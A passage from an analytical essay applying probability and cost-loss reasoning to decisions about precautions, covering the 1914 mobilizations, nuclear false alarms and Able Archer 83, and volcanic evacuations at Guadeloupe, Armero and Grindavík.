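Schelling proposed making it safer to wait. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 article for an air force magazine, he called for nuclear forces that could survive an attack and so need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first warning. A country with such forces has little reason to rush into an alert, and its adversary would gain little by striking them first.

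### July 1914

The standard example of military precautions leading to war is the crisis that followed the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on 28 June 1914. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and obtained a promise of German support. Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally.

| 1914 | |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia an ultimatum that expires in 48 hours. |
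| 24–25 July | Russia's leaders agree in principle to mobilize four military districts against Austria-Hungary if necessary. Austria-Hungary orders a partial mobilization against Serbia. |
| 26 July | Russia begins its "period preparatory to war", which includes returning troops from exercises to barracks, cancelling leave and calling up some reservists near the frontier. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
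| 29 July | Germany warns Russia that further preparations would force it to mobilize. Tsar Nicholas II approves general mobilization, then replaces it in the evening with a partial one. |
| 30 July | The tsar changes his mind again and orders general mobilization from the next day. |
| 31 July | Germany declares a "state of imminent danger of war" and gives Russia 12 hours to stop. Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization. |
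| 1 August | France and Germany mobilize. Germany declares war on Russia. |
| 2–4 August | German troops enter Luxembourg and then Belgium. Germany declares war on France, and Britain declares war on Germany. |

Mobilization meant something different in each country. Russia's army could assemble and then wait inside its borders for weeks. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, so its plan sent most of the army west to defeat France in about six weeks, before the slower Russians were ready. The plan also required German troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days of the order to mobilize. In 1913, the German general staff had stopped updating its alternative plan for a campaign mainly against Russia.

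Russian mobilization therefore threatened Germany even if it was purely defensive, because every day of it used up time that the German plan depended on. Russia also had no proper plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone, and its generals warned that improvising one would disrupt a general mobilization later.

Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, spent about an hour on 30 July persuading the tsar to order general mobilization. According to his ministry's diary, he argued that Germany had already decided on war, so Russia should make sure it was ready rather than worry that its preparations would cause a war. In the formula's terms, he was telling the tsar that p was so high that q hardly mattered.

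War would have had to be very likely already to justify Russia's mobilizing at once. Suppose mobilizing averted a fifth of Russia's loss in a war, did harm equal to 2% of that loss, and had a 90% chance of bringing on a war that was not otherwise coming. Mobilizing then makes sense only if the probability of war is already above 84%.

Historians still disagree about whether mobilization plans brought on the First World War. A. J. P. Taylor called it a "war by timetable", in which military schedules left diplomats too little time. Van Evera (1984) stresses that the schedules were dangerous because Europeans increasingly believed attackers would have the advantage and wars would be short, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence. Scott Sagan replied in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that the offensive plans also served the alliances, because Russia could have concentrated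 on defeating Austria-Hungary if Germany had only defended its own borders.

Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990/91), disputed the idea that military plans trapped unsuspecting politicians. He argued that Russian leaders ordered general mobilization knowing it would almost certainly mean war with Germany. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a published debate, he says that the Germans were reacting to Russian moves more than many historians allow, and that Russia and France hid their preparations, which suggests they knew the risk. He also doubts that military timetables cut short a promising negotiation, because hardly anyone had thought about the terms of a settlement. The danger of war also gave governments their reason to compromise, so they could not have removed the danger first and then negotiated.

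Two contributors to the same debate put most of the blame on Germany. Dale Copeland thinks its leaders preferred a continental war to a local punishment of Serbia because they wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong. In his view, Russia and France mobilized only because they rightly saw that war was days away, so the exact order of the mobilizations is a distraction. Stephen Schuker agrees that only Germany's leaders looked for an excuse to strike first, and adds that they had no intelligence showing that a rearmed Russia would turn on them. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, finds German fears of a rearmed Russia less unreasonable than Schuker does.

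If Copeland is right, p was close to 1 by 30 July and Russia's order was a sensible response to a true alarm. Trachtenberg's account allows for a lower p and treats the order itself as a large part of what brought on the war. The sequence of orders fits both views. Choosing between them would require knowing what Germany would have done if Russia had waited. On the night of 29–30 July, the German chancellor did briefly press Austria-Hungary to accept mediation.

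Levy concluded that leaders' interests and the constraints on them had already made war likely by the time of the assassination in 1914, and that decision-makers had only a little room to manoeuvre. Yet Levy and Mulligan (2021), in *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, point out that crises in 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 passed without a war between the great powers, under similar conditions. In the winter of 1912–13 Russia kept conscripts in the ranks after their service had ended, Austria-Hungary reinforced its border with Russia, and both later stood down. In November 1912 the tsar had been ready to mobilize part of his army against Austria-Hungary. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, said he talked the tsar out of it by arguing that it would mean war with Germany.

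Limited precautions did not lead automatically to war, at least when each side left the other time to reconsider. Mobilization alone probably did not cause the war of 1914, because Austria-Hungary was already at war with Serbia, with German support, before Russia mobilized. But Russia's general mobilization removed most of the remaining chance of stopping that war from spreading, given Germany's planned response.

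### False alarms from missile-warning computers

Nuclear missiles reduced the time for such decisions from days to minutes. They also meant that the first evidence of an attack would be a signal from a machine, which could be wrong.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters in Colorado, at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, found that none had detected a launch, and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false. By then fighters had taken off, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without the president on board.

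*The War Scare That Wasn't*, a 2020 article by Miles based largely on archives in former communist countries, describes the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. A satellite system only a year old reported a "mass launch" of American missiles. The Soviet Union had at most 25 minutes' warning. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, immediately judged the alarm false, and the General Staff in Moscow accepted his judgement at once. According to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, Petrov broke protocol by not informing his superiors, but this is hard to reconcile with the General Staff's agreement.

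In most accounts the system reported only five missiles, and Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds. A report of so few missiles would be unlikely in a real attack but fairly likely in a malfunction, so he had reason to distrust the alarm. The ground radars later detected nothing.

The value of a second sensor is easy to calculate. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, and a satellite system detects every attack but gives a false alarm one day in 1,000. After an alarm, the probability of an attack is about 1%. If radars that detect 95% of attacks then show nothing, the probability falls to about one in 2,000. If the radars seldom give false alarms, responding only when both systems report an attack would stop most false alarms from causing a war, but it would also mean not responding to the 5% of real attacks that the radars miss.

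Checking a warning against a second source works only if the two sources can fail separately. In 1979 several command posts saw the same false picture on their screens, but it had come from one faulty source, so their agreement was no evidence that the picture was accurate. Checking also takes time, and the American Pershing 2 missiles due in West Germany at the end of 1983 would leave less of it, because they would reach Soviet territory far sooner than missiles launched from the United States. According to Miles, the former commander of Soviet missile defence later compared the new American missiles in Europe to a "cocked pistol" at Moscow's temple.

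### Able Archer 83

In early November 1983 the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for starting a nuclear war. In that year's scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually answered with nuclear strikes. Relations with Moscow were already bad. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in late October the United States had invaded Grenada.

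Parts of the exercise looked more realistic than in earlier years. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, counted at least four new components. A British intelligence report of March 1984 described changes to the message formats. It also described messages, sent before the exercise, that moved forces on paper from normal readiness through successive stages to general alert. Earlier exercises in the series had started at general alert. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that some aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

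The Soviet Union was building a system to detect a surprise nuclear attack, known as RYaN from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983, the KGB told officers at some of its foreign posts to look for warning signs such as unusually full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and the removal of museum treasures. Computers were meant to combine these signs into an estimate of the danger.

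Most of these signs have innocent explanations, so the likelihood ratio of any one of them must be low. The reporting rules made this worse. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said foreign posts had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. An officer who passes on every alarm has a hit rate and a false alarm rate both close to 100%, so his reports carry almost no information. If Moscow did not allow for this, its own demand for warnings would have looked like growing evidence of an attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of advisers outside the American intelligence agencies, later described such a "self-reinforcing cycle".

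The cycle requires leaders who trusted the system, and Miles found little evidence of any. In 1983 RYaN belonged to a KGB research institute, where officials were still arguing about which signs to include. They did not settle on the final list of 292 until 1986. The head of East German foreign intelligence thought the project a "burdensome waste of time", and Gordievsky himself said that Soviet professionals did not take it seriously.

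### The alert that General Perroots did not answer

In 1983 Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots was head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. His *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989), a classified memorandum written as he was retiring, describes an unusual alert in the Soviet air force. On the morning of 5 November 1983 he read an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert on the evening of 2 November. One squadron in each regiment was to load its weapons and be ready to take off within 30 minutes. If the order applied equally to every regiment, at least 108 aircraft were involved. One squadron had asked to leave off a jamming pod because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance, and his analysts inferred that it was loading weapons it had never carried before.

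Perroots's commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the actual readiness of American forces, which were then only simulating an alert. Perroots advised waiting because the evidence was insufficient. The Soviet aircraft returned to normal several days later.

A second intercept report, on 2 December, showed that the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Soviet air units had stopped flying. The American warning system took about a week to detect the halt, partly because a weekend and the Soviet national holiday on 7 November could explain the lack of flights. Perroots wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known all this at the time. He later learned from Gordievsky that analysts in Moscow had expected a Western attack to start from the alert stage that NATO was then simulating.

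The missing reports made a Soviet attack look more likely, which raises p and strengthens the case for an American alert. But nervous crews with nuclear weapons loaded are also more likely to react violently to an alert, which raises q and weakens the case. Suppose an alert cost almost nothing and would have averted a fifth of the loss from an attack. With a q of 1%, Perroots should have recommended an alert once the chance of an attack passed 5%. If the fuller picture raised q to 10%, the threshold would have been 33%. So even if he had learned that an attack was several times more likely than he thought, he could still have been right to wait.

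In its 1990 report, the advisory board praised the decision as "fortuitous, if ill-informed". According to the CIA's *Comments on Memorandum of Lieutenant General Perroots*, Perroots believed he had made the right judgement for the wrong reasons. The CIA agreed that Washington needed to get better assessments to commanders more quickly. It noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone on high alert, and reported Perroots's worry that another officer in his place might order a precautionary alert that led to escalation.

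### How frightened was Moscow?

American intelligence agencies at first concluded, in a special estimate of May 1984, that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. The estimate's author, Fritz Ermarth, later said that the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans". The advisory board disagreed after reviewing hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that the exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it thought at least some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counter a NATO strike. Jones and colleagues published the board's report after a 12-year effort to have it declassified. They also list 36 Soviet intelligence flights and the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them.

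Miles thinks the board was wrong about the leaders. The story that Able Archer nearly caused a war goes back mostly to Gordievsky, who recalled a telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases. Nobody has found the telegram in the open archives. Miles agrees with the historian Mark Kramer, who thinks that KGB posts passed on unfounded rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misread them.

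The documents from Moscow's allies don't suggest alarm. The East German military knew the scenario's outline in advance, and a well-placed East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers monitored NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognize a real order to release weapons. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership committee, had held an emergency meeting over the Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters.

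Miles makes two further arguments that seem weaker to the extent that they depend on disputed dates. He says that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to nuclear use, and that frightened leaders would hardly have ended it then. But the board says the ban on flying lasted until 10 November, and Miles himself elsewhere dates the nuclear phase from 7 November. The start of the exercise is also uncertain. Perroots gives 3 November and the British report gives 2 November. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter citing a US Air Force report from the time, rejects the dates of 2–11 November. If the exercise proper began on 7 November, the Soviet alert started five days earlier, perhaps in response to the preliminary messages or to something else.

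His other argument is that the General Staff would not have accepted Petrov's judgement so readily in September if it had expected an attack. This is good evidence about September, but Grenada and the exercise came later.

Documents released since his article make the military reaction look more serious. In 2021 the State Department published the Perroots memorandum, including the reference to nuclear preparations in Poland. The National Security Archive (2025) cites a confidential Soviet analysis from February 1984, in a General Staff journal, whose author had difficulty telling NATO's 1983 exercises from real preparations for a large attack. Because the analysis was not meant for the public, it is harder to dismiss as propaganda, although officers may also exaggerate threats when writing for colleagues. The Archive also reports that the State Department has since deleted the 15 pages containing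 the memorandum from its official history without announcing it.

None of the new documents shows the Politburo expecting an attack. In its reply to Perroots, the CIA offered other explanations for Soviet behaviour in those years. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, may have encouraged fear of the West to win military support, and some analysts thought Moscow wanted Washington to see the Soviet preparations and soften US policy. Most likely, air force commanders took serious precautions, including nuclear ones, while the leaders above them did not believe war was imminent.

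That reading makes a deliberate Soviet first strike in response to the exercise alone very improbable. But Perroots had to decide whether to answer the Soviet alert with an American one, and the reading is weaker evidence of how Soviet leaders would have reacted to that. The leaders whose calm Miles documents were getting no reports of real NATO preparations from their spies and listening posts. An American alert would have given those sources real preparations to report, and a CIA study of Soviet doctrine found a strong bias towards striking first once NATO's use of nuclear weapons seemed imminent. The probability that Soviet leaders would then have struck, q, is unknown, but Perroots's decision depended on it.

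Perroots spent the next six months trying to interest colleagues in the episode. He suggested moving the exercise away from the November holiday, so that a real halt in Soviet flying would stand out. A memorandum that a senior official circulated at the CIA in March 1984 shows that some people in the government were considering another precaution, telling the Soviet Union about nuclear exercises in advance.

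## Guadeloupe 1976 and Armero 1985: an evacuation without an eruption, and an eruption without an evacuation

Unlike Perroots, officials who evacuate people from around a volcano don't risk provoking the disaster they fear. But an evacuation can empty a region for months, and it costs money. In 1976 the French authorities on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe moved about 73,600 people away from the volcano La Soufrière, and the large eruption they feared never came. In 1985 the Colombian authorities had not evacuated the town of Armero when the volcano Nevado del Ruiz erupted, and a mudflow killed about 22,000 people there.

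### Unrest at La Soufrière

La Soufrière did explode in 1976, but only with steam. In a steam explosion, underground heat turns groundwater to steam, which bursts out with old rock and ash. In a magmatic eruption, fresh molten rock (magma) reaches the surface and can send avalanches of hot gas and ash over nearby towns. In 1902 one such avalanche from Mount Pelée, on the French island of Martinique, killed about 28,000 people. La Soufrière's last confirmed major magmatic eruption was in 1530, and five episodes of explosions between 1690 and 1956 had involved only steam.

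*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest chronology of the crisis. Instruments on the island normally recorded about 15 earthquakes a month. The number began to climb in July 1975, and by the following spring it was about 45 times normal. In May 1976 the president of France visited and asked for a policy of zero risk. On 8 July a steam explosion caused 20 minutes of darkness, and about 25,000 people fled without an official order. Two days later the prefect, the senior French official on the island, asked people to return to normal life. Nearly all of those who had fled were back by 22 July.

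The earthquakes became still more frequent in August. On 10 August, John Tomblin, a seismologist from Trinidad whom the prefect had invited, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present. If it was, he put the chance of a large eruption at 50%, which made the overall chance 12.5%. Within three days, scientists examining the ash reported that 40% of it was fresh volcanic glass. Such glass forms when magma cools quickly, so the report implied that new magma was close to the surface.

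On 15 August Tomblin and two French colleagues told officials that the process was irreversible and that people had to leave. The prefect ordered a complete evacuation within 24 hours. About 33,600 people had left since 12 August, and the other 40,000 were out by nine that evening. Roughly 2,000 refused to go. The next day the prefect put the chance that nothing would happen at one in 10,000.

Tomblin's odds could not support that figure, even with the report of fresh glass. Even if magma was certainly near the surface, they put the chance of a large eruption at only 50%. Suppose analysts report fresh glass in 90% of cases where magma is near the surface and in 10% of cases where it isn't. The report then raises the chance of magma from 25% to 75%, and the chance of a large eruption to about 38%. If analysts often mistake old glass for new, and report fresh glass in half of the cases without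 magma, the chance of a large eruption rises only to about 19%.

On 19 September the Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States reported that ash from the July explosion contained no fresh glass, and two days later a French laboratory reported no evidence of new magmatic gas. Researchers later identified the glass as material from the 1530 eruption that the steam had thrown out again.

### Allègre and Tazieff

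Neither Claude Allègre nor Haroun Tazieff was on the island when the prefect ordered the evacuation, though people often remember it as the outcome of their quarrel. On 8 August, Allègre, a geochemist, had become director of the Paris institute responsible for the volcano, but he did not arrive until 28 August. Tazieff, a celebrated volcanologist who ran the institute's volcano observatories, had left for Ecuador on 26 July. Their public argument was mostly about whether the danger was real enough to keep people away.

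Tazieff had argued since July that no magma was involved and that clear signs would precede anything worse. On 30 August the second-largest explosion of the crisis caught him and Allègre at the summit and injured Tazieff. The next day he still said people could safely return to work during the day. Allègre and a colleague disagreed in an official report of 15 September, which rejected any optimistic interpretation and called major events likely within weeks or months. In October Tazieff attacked the institute's mistaken report of fresh glass. The institute's scientific board dismissed him from his post on 27 October.

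Tazieff was right that no magma would erupt. Like Zeira's success in May 1973, this is weak evidence of good judgement, because a large eruption was unlikely anyway by Tomblin's odds. Zeira's reputation rose after his success, but Tazieff lost his job.

The prefect let people back in stages. From 6 September, residents of the less threatened areas could return to work by day, and some could stay overnight from early October. In mid-November an international committee endorsed the August evacuation, judged the remaining danger low and recommended that people return. The evacuation officially ended on 15 December. There were 26 explosions in all, the last on 1 March 1977, and they killed nobody.

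Hincks and colleagues cite a cost of about $342 million at 1976 exchange rates, or 60% of Guadeloupe's annual economic output. The estimate leaves out livestock and uninsured belongings, but it looks high for an evacuation alone. The evacuees were a little under a quarter of the population, so their entire output for half a year would have been only about 11% of the island's annual total. The rest presumably includes relief, damage from ash and losses that continued after people went home.

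Some of the harm was political. *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues, 2015) describes how the evacuation reinforced an existing policy of moving the banana port from Basse-Terre, the administrative capital, to Pointe-à-Pitre. Basse-Terre's economy suffered badly and its residents felt abandoned. Many people on the island still think that officials exaggerated the risk for political reasons, and the affair left a distrust of scientists.

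It is not known whether this distrust would reduce compliance with another evacuation order, because La Soufrière has not required one since. There is a little evidence from 1976, when about 97% of the population at risk left in August even though the July flight had been a false alarm for the 25,000 people who took part. But the authorities had not told them to flee in July, so they could not blame the prefect for a false warning.

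### What the evidence justified

Hincks and colleagues estimated how likely a magmatic eruption had been, given the evidence available at the time. They used a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked causes and effects with a probability attached to every link. It included both hidden processes, such as magma rising below the volcano, and things scientists could observe in 1976, such as earthquakes, tilting ground, sulphur dioxide and fresh glass. Given a set of observations, the network applies Bayes' rule along all the links at once to calculate the probability of an eruption in the next three months.

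There were too few past eruptions to estimate the links from data, so seven volcanologists estimated them over two days in 2007. For each of 62 quantities, they gave a central estimate and a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. The researchers weighted the experts equally and ran the network 10,000 times with values drawn from the combined ranges.

Until early July 1976, the probability of a magmatic eruption was almost certainly below 1%. It was about 30% from 9 July and peaked at the end of August. On 31 August the average estimates were 50% for no eruption and about 40% for a magmatic eruption or blast. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the decision to evacuate was rational and that the very definite views of some scientists were hard to justify.

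Their conclusion doesn't depend on the mistaken report of glass, which came a month after the probability had reached 30%. The size of the estimate is less convincing. A jump from under 1% to 30% within days, after a year of mounting earthquakes, suggests that the result is sensitive to how the network divides observations into "low" and "high". The researchers admit that some of their probabilities may be too high and that they didn't question the experts very thoroughly. The experts also knew how the crisis had ended, but if that affected their estimates, it should have lowered them.

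The volcano's history suggests a lower number. None of the five known steam episodes from 1690 to 1956 led to a magmatic eruption. A common rule for such small samples adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives a probability of one in seven, or 14%. This is close to Tomblin's 12.5%, although the earthquakes of 1976 were a reason for a higher estimate.

The Guadeloupe evacuation was probably a response to a real danger that did not come about. This conclusion depends on the more widely accepted explanation, that magma or its heat and gases disturbed the volcano from below and the groundwater absorbed enough of the energy to prevent an eruption. A rival explanation is that minerals sealed the underground water channels and pressure built up without any change in the magma.

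### A year of warnings at Nevado del Ruiz

Nevado del Ruiz is 5,389 metres high and has an ice cap, so even a modest eruption can melt enough ice to send a mudflow, or *lahar*, down the valleys. Scientific American's *November 13 1985 the Nevado del Ruiz lahars* describes a mudflow in 1845 that killed 1,000 people in the Lagunillas valley, where Armero later stood.

Earthquakes and steam at the summit began in November 1984. *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe* (Voight, 1990) describes a long period when institutions did not believe in the danger. A steam explosion on 11 September 1985 changed that, and intensive preparations followed. In early October, INGEOMINAS, Colombia's geological agency, had a preliminary hazard map showing which towns mudflows could reach.

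Voight concludes that the government acted responsibly on the whole but was unwilling to bear "the economic or political costs of early evacuation or a false alarm". Scientists had foreseen the hazard accurately but could not reliably predict when the volcano would erupt. He therefore calls the catastrophe a "calculated risk". This is his judgement of why many officials acted as they did over a year, and some may never have weighed the consequences so deliberately.

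Most of the times below come from the National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991), which is based on an American team's visit soon after the disaster. The team could not confirm every message, and many of the people who could have confirmed them were dead.

| 13 November 1985 | |
|---|---|
| About 15:00 | A steam explosion sends up a column of black ash. |
| About 17:00 | Ash falls on Armero. The regional emergency committee meets in the city of Ibagué and uses the hazard map to pick out towns, including Armero, that should prepare to evacuate. |
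| About 19:00 | The meeting ends. A severe storm begins, and Armero loses electricity at intervals during the evening. |
| About 19:30 | The Red Cross in Ibagué reportedly orders an evacuation by radio to its office in Armero. |
| 21:08 | The main eruption begins and melts part of the ice cap. |
| About 21:45 | The regional civil defence director hears of the eruption. He tries to order an evacuation by radio but cannot reach Armero. |
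| About 22:30 | Radio messages warn that an "avalanche" is heading for Armero. |
| After 23:00 | The mudflow reaches the town. |

Most families stayed at home. Radio announcements had urged calm after the ash fell, and a priest had offered reassurance at a six o'clock mass. The mayor reportedly expected the mud to move slowly and leave plenty of time to act. By some accounts, the mud swept him away while he was telling someone over his radio that he didn't think there was much danger. Some people escaped because relatives upstream heard the mudflow and telephoned them.

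### Forecasting the danger and acting on it

The claim that Colombian scientists forecast the disaster and officials ignored them is correct about the place and the kind of danger, which were on the map, but only partly correct about the timing. Nobody could have named 13 November a month ahead, and before the mudflow was in sight the committee itself was quite uncertain that an evacuation was necessary.

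After 21:08, however, a warning no longer depended on a forecast, because the eruption had begun. The mud took about two hours to arrive, and many residents could have walked to higher ground in less than half an hour. The National Research Council estimates that local officials had up to an hour and three-quarters to raise a general alarm, and that doing so might have saved thousands of lives. The message either did not reach the officials in Armero or did not convince them, and they had no agreed way of passing it on to the public, as the meeting to settle that was not due until 15 November.

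Reluctance to risk a false alarm helps to explain why Armero still had its full population that evening. It doesn't explain the last six hours well, because the regional committee did recommend preparations and someone apparently ordered an evacuation. The two failures are connected, because officials who decline to evacuate early are relying on a last-minute warning to reach everyone, much as Israel's leaders in 1973 relied on 48 hours' notice to mobilize. Colombian officials chose to wait without a tested way to warn the town at night.

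No document seems to show that Guadeloupe made Colombian officials reluctant to evacuate, though it was the most notorious false alarm in volcanology and only nine years old. The National Research Council's account of the night doesn't mention Guadeloupe, and the officials had enough reasons of their own to dislike an expensive evacuation. Tomblin, at least, could have passed on the experience of Guadeloupe. He had given the odds in 1976, and he went to Colombia in late September 1985 for the United Nations disaster relief office. But his presence doesn't show that Guadeloupe discouraged anyone, and he had supported the evacuation there.

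A warning worked at the same volcano in 1989. Flórez and Garzón report that Colombian scientists issued daily updates when the earthquakes increased, and on 30 August told the local community to evacuate because an eruption was imminent. The volcano erupted and nobody died.

### When an evacuation pays for itself

Gordon Woo, who models catastrophe risks, and the geophysicist Warner Marzocchi adapted the cost-loss rule to volcanic evacuations in papers of 2007 and 2008. Let c be the cost per person moved, s the share of those people who would die in an eruption if they stayed, and v the value placed on saving a life. Moving N people costs Nc. If the probability of an eruption during the evacuation is p, it saves psN lives on average, worth psNv. N cancels out, so evacuating is worthwhile when

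p > c/(sv)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It depends only on how much it costs to move each person and how deadly it would be to stay, not on the size of the town.

Governments estimate v from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $27 to avoid a one in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $2.7 million to save one life on average. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) reports that New Zealand uses about $2.7 million and the United States $12.5 million. Adjusted for American inflation, these are roughly $600,000 and $2.3 million in 1976 prices. The Guadeloupe evacuation cost about $4,650 per evacuee. The table gives the break-even probabilities.

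| Share who would have died in an eruption | Life valued at $600,000 | Life valued at $2.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 20% |
| 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Tomblin's 12.5% is high enough to justify the evacuation, even with the lower value of life, if a tenth of the people would have died. That would be about 7,400 deaths, roughly a quarter of the toll in Martinique in 1902. If only one in a hundred would have died, 12.5% is too low with either value, and the network's 40% is high enough only with the American value.

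The share who would die also depends on where people live. A new risk map that reached the prefect on 6 September showed part of the evacuated area, including the towns of Capesterre and Vieux-Habitants, as much less threatened than before. People there may have belonged in the top row, while those just below the volcano were closer to the bottom one. Evacuating the nearest towns was probably right, but the case for moving everyone is weaker, unless the $342 million greatly overstates the evacuation's cost.

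Most of the cost came from the length of the evacuation, so the rule also applies to each decision to extend it. Over four months, the cost averaged about $1,200 per person per month. In the 10% row, with the lower value of life, extending the evacuation by a month would have been justified if the chance of an eruption in that month was at least about 2%. The prefect could reasonably have kept the most exposed towns empty for some time after the laboratories had corrected the mistake about the glass. Under a policy of literally zero risk, no one could ever have returned.

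There is no published estimate of what evacuating Armero would have cost, so the 'cost' used here is based on Guadeloupe. In 1985 prices, an evacuation of four to six months would have cost about $8,800 a person, and the New Zealand value of a life is about $1.1 million. Both figures are too high for Colombia, which was much poorer, but the break-even probability depends only on their ratio, which stays the same if both fall in proportion to income. The mudflow killed about three-quarters of Armero's inhabitants, so a long evacuation was worthwhile if the chance of such a mudflow was above 1%.

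Ruiz had produced deadly mudflows in 1595 and 1845. Two in 390 years is a chance of about 0.2% in any given five months. Evidence only about five times more likely before an eruption than at other times would have raised that chance to 1%. Ten months of unrest and the explosion of 11 September were surely stronger evidence than that, so evacuating Armero in the autumn would have been justified, even though it might well have been a false alarm.

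A single night on higher ground would have cost much less. At the same daily cost, it would have been worthwhile at a probability of about one in 11,000.

These calculations, like the one for Israel in 1973, use a loss that the decision-makers did not expect. The mayor and others who expected a flood like a recent one that had done little damage would have put the share of deaths far lower. If they expected 1% to die, the long evacuation was justified only if the chance of disaster was at least 80%, so refusing it was consistent with their beliefs. One night away was justified at a chance of only 0.7%. With ash falling from a volcano that had been restless for a year, that should have been an easy decision even for someone who badly underestimated the mudflow. But the National Research Council doubts that people would have followed a vague recommendation to leave home in the dark and the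 rain before anyone had seen the mudflow.

### Scoring eruption forecasts in money

Officials in both cases relied on a few experts' judgement. Ardid and colleagues asked what an automatic forecast would be worth if officials acted on every alarm. Their machine-learning model uses the past 96 hours of ground shaking to estimate how likely an eruption is in the next 48 hours, on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained it on records from 24 volcanoes and tested it on past records from five others, counting an alarm as false if no eruption followed within 48 hours.

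The measure they use is potential economic value. If C is the cost of a false alarm, b the number of false alarms, m the share of eruptions missed and L the loss when nobody acts, then

value = 1 − (Cb + Lm)/L

A perfect forecast has a value of 1. A value of 0 means officials would have done as well without the forecast, and a negative value means they would have done better without it.

At four of the volcanoes, the researchers compared the cumulative cost of acting on the alarms with the cost of never acting.

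| Volcano | Alarm threshold | Eruptions in the test | Reduction in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whakaari, New Zealand | 0.60 | 5 | 36% |
| Ontake, Japan | 0.80 | 1 | 90% |
| Ruapehu, New Zealand | 0.80 | 2 | 46% |
| Copahue, Chile and Argentina | 0.60 | 5 | 40% |

Sudden eruptions killed 22 people at Whakaari in 2019 and 63 at Ontake in 2014. The losses at Ruapehu and Copahue are hypothetical. Ardid and colleagues conclude that reducing misses matters more than accuracy and that agencies should lean towards issuing more alarms, as long as people keep responding to them.

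The system's 90% saving at Ontake follows from an assumed cost of $1 million for each day the mountain is closed and a loss of $400 million from the eruption. The system gave 40 false alarms and missed no eruptions, so the false alarms would have cost $40 million, a tenth of the loss the system would have prevented. But the test covers only 2013 and 2014, an unusually bad two years that include the deadly eruption. If false alarms continued at 20 a year, they would cost $400 million in 20 years. The system would therefore lose money unless a disaster on the scale of 2014 came more often than once in 20 years, and Ontake's other recent eruptions were far less deadly.

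At Whakaari the researchers also tried a steadier alarm, which switches on at 0.7 and stays on until the risk has been low for five days. It would have been active on 118 of 1,645 days from 2015 to 2020, including the days before the fatal eruption. At NZ$0.5 million a day, closing the island on those days would have cost about US$40 million. The 22 deaths are valued at $59 million using New Zealand's value of a life and $275 million using the American value. So the closures would have been worthwhile, though only narrowly by New Zealand's value.

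The paper's dollar savings are harder to follow. It reports $220 million saved at Whakaari with a value of 0.55, which implies avoidable losses of about $400 million, or $80 million for each of the five eruptions, but its stated central assumption is $20 million for a missed eruption.

The thresholds also can't be the probabilities used in the cost-loss rule. If a closure costs $1 million and a disaster costs $400 million, officials at Ontake should act whenever the chance of an eruption that day exceeds 0.25%, yet the test used a threshold of 0.80. The model's output is better understood as a measure of how strong the evidence is, and an agency has to learn from experience which value corresponds to 0.25%. Ardid and colleagues accept that nobody can know the best threshold in advance. They suggest starting at 0.65 to 0.70, where the forecasts had positive value under a wide range of cost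 assumptions.

The people who lose money from false alarms are often not the people the alarms protect. On Whakaari, tour operators would have lost income on each of the 118 days, while visitors would have faced most of the danger if the island had stayed open.

### Grindavík since 2023

Officials in Iceland have recently had to make such decisions repeatedly for Grindavík, a fishing town of about 3,800 people. On 10 November 2023, intense earthquakes and ground movement showed that magma was spreading beneath the town. Scientists could not rule out an eruption in the town itself, and the authorities ordered everyone to leave that night.

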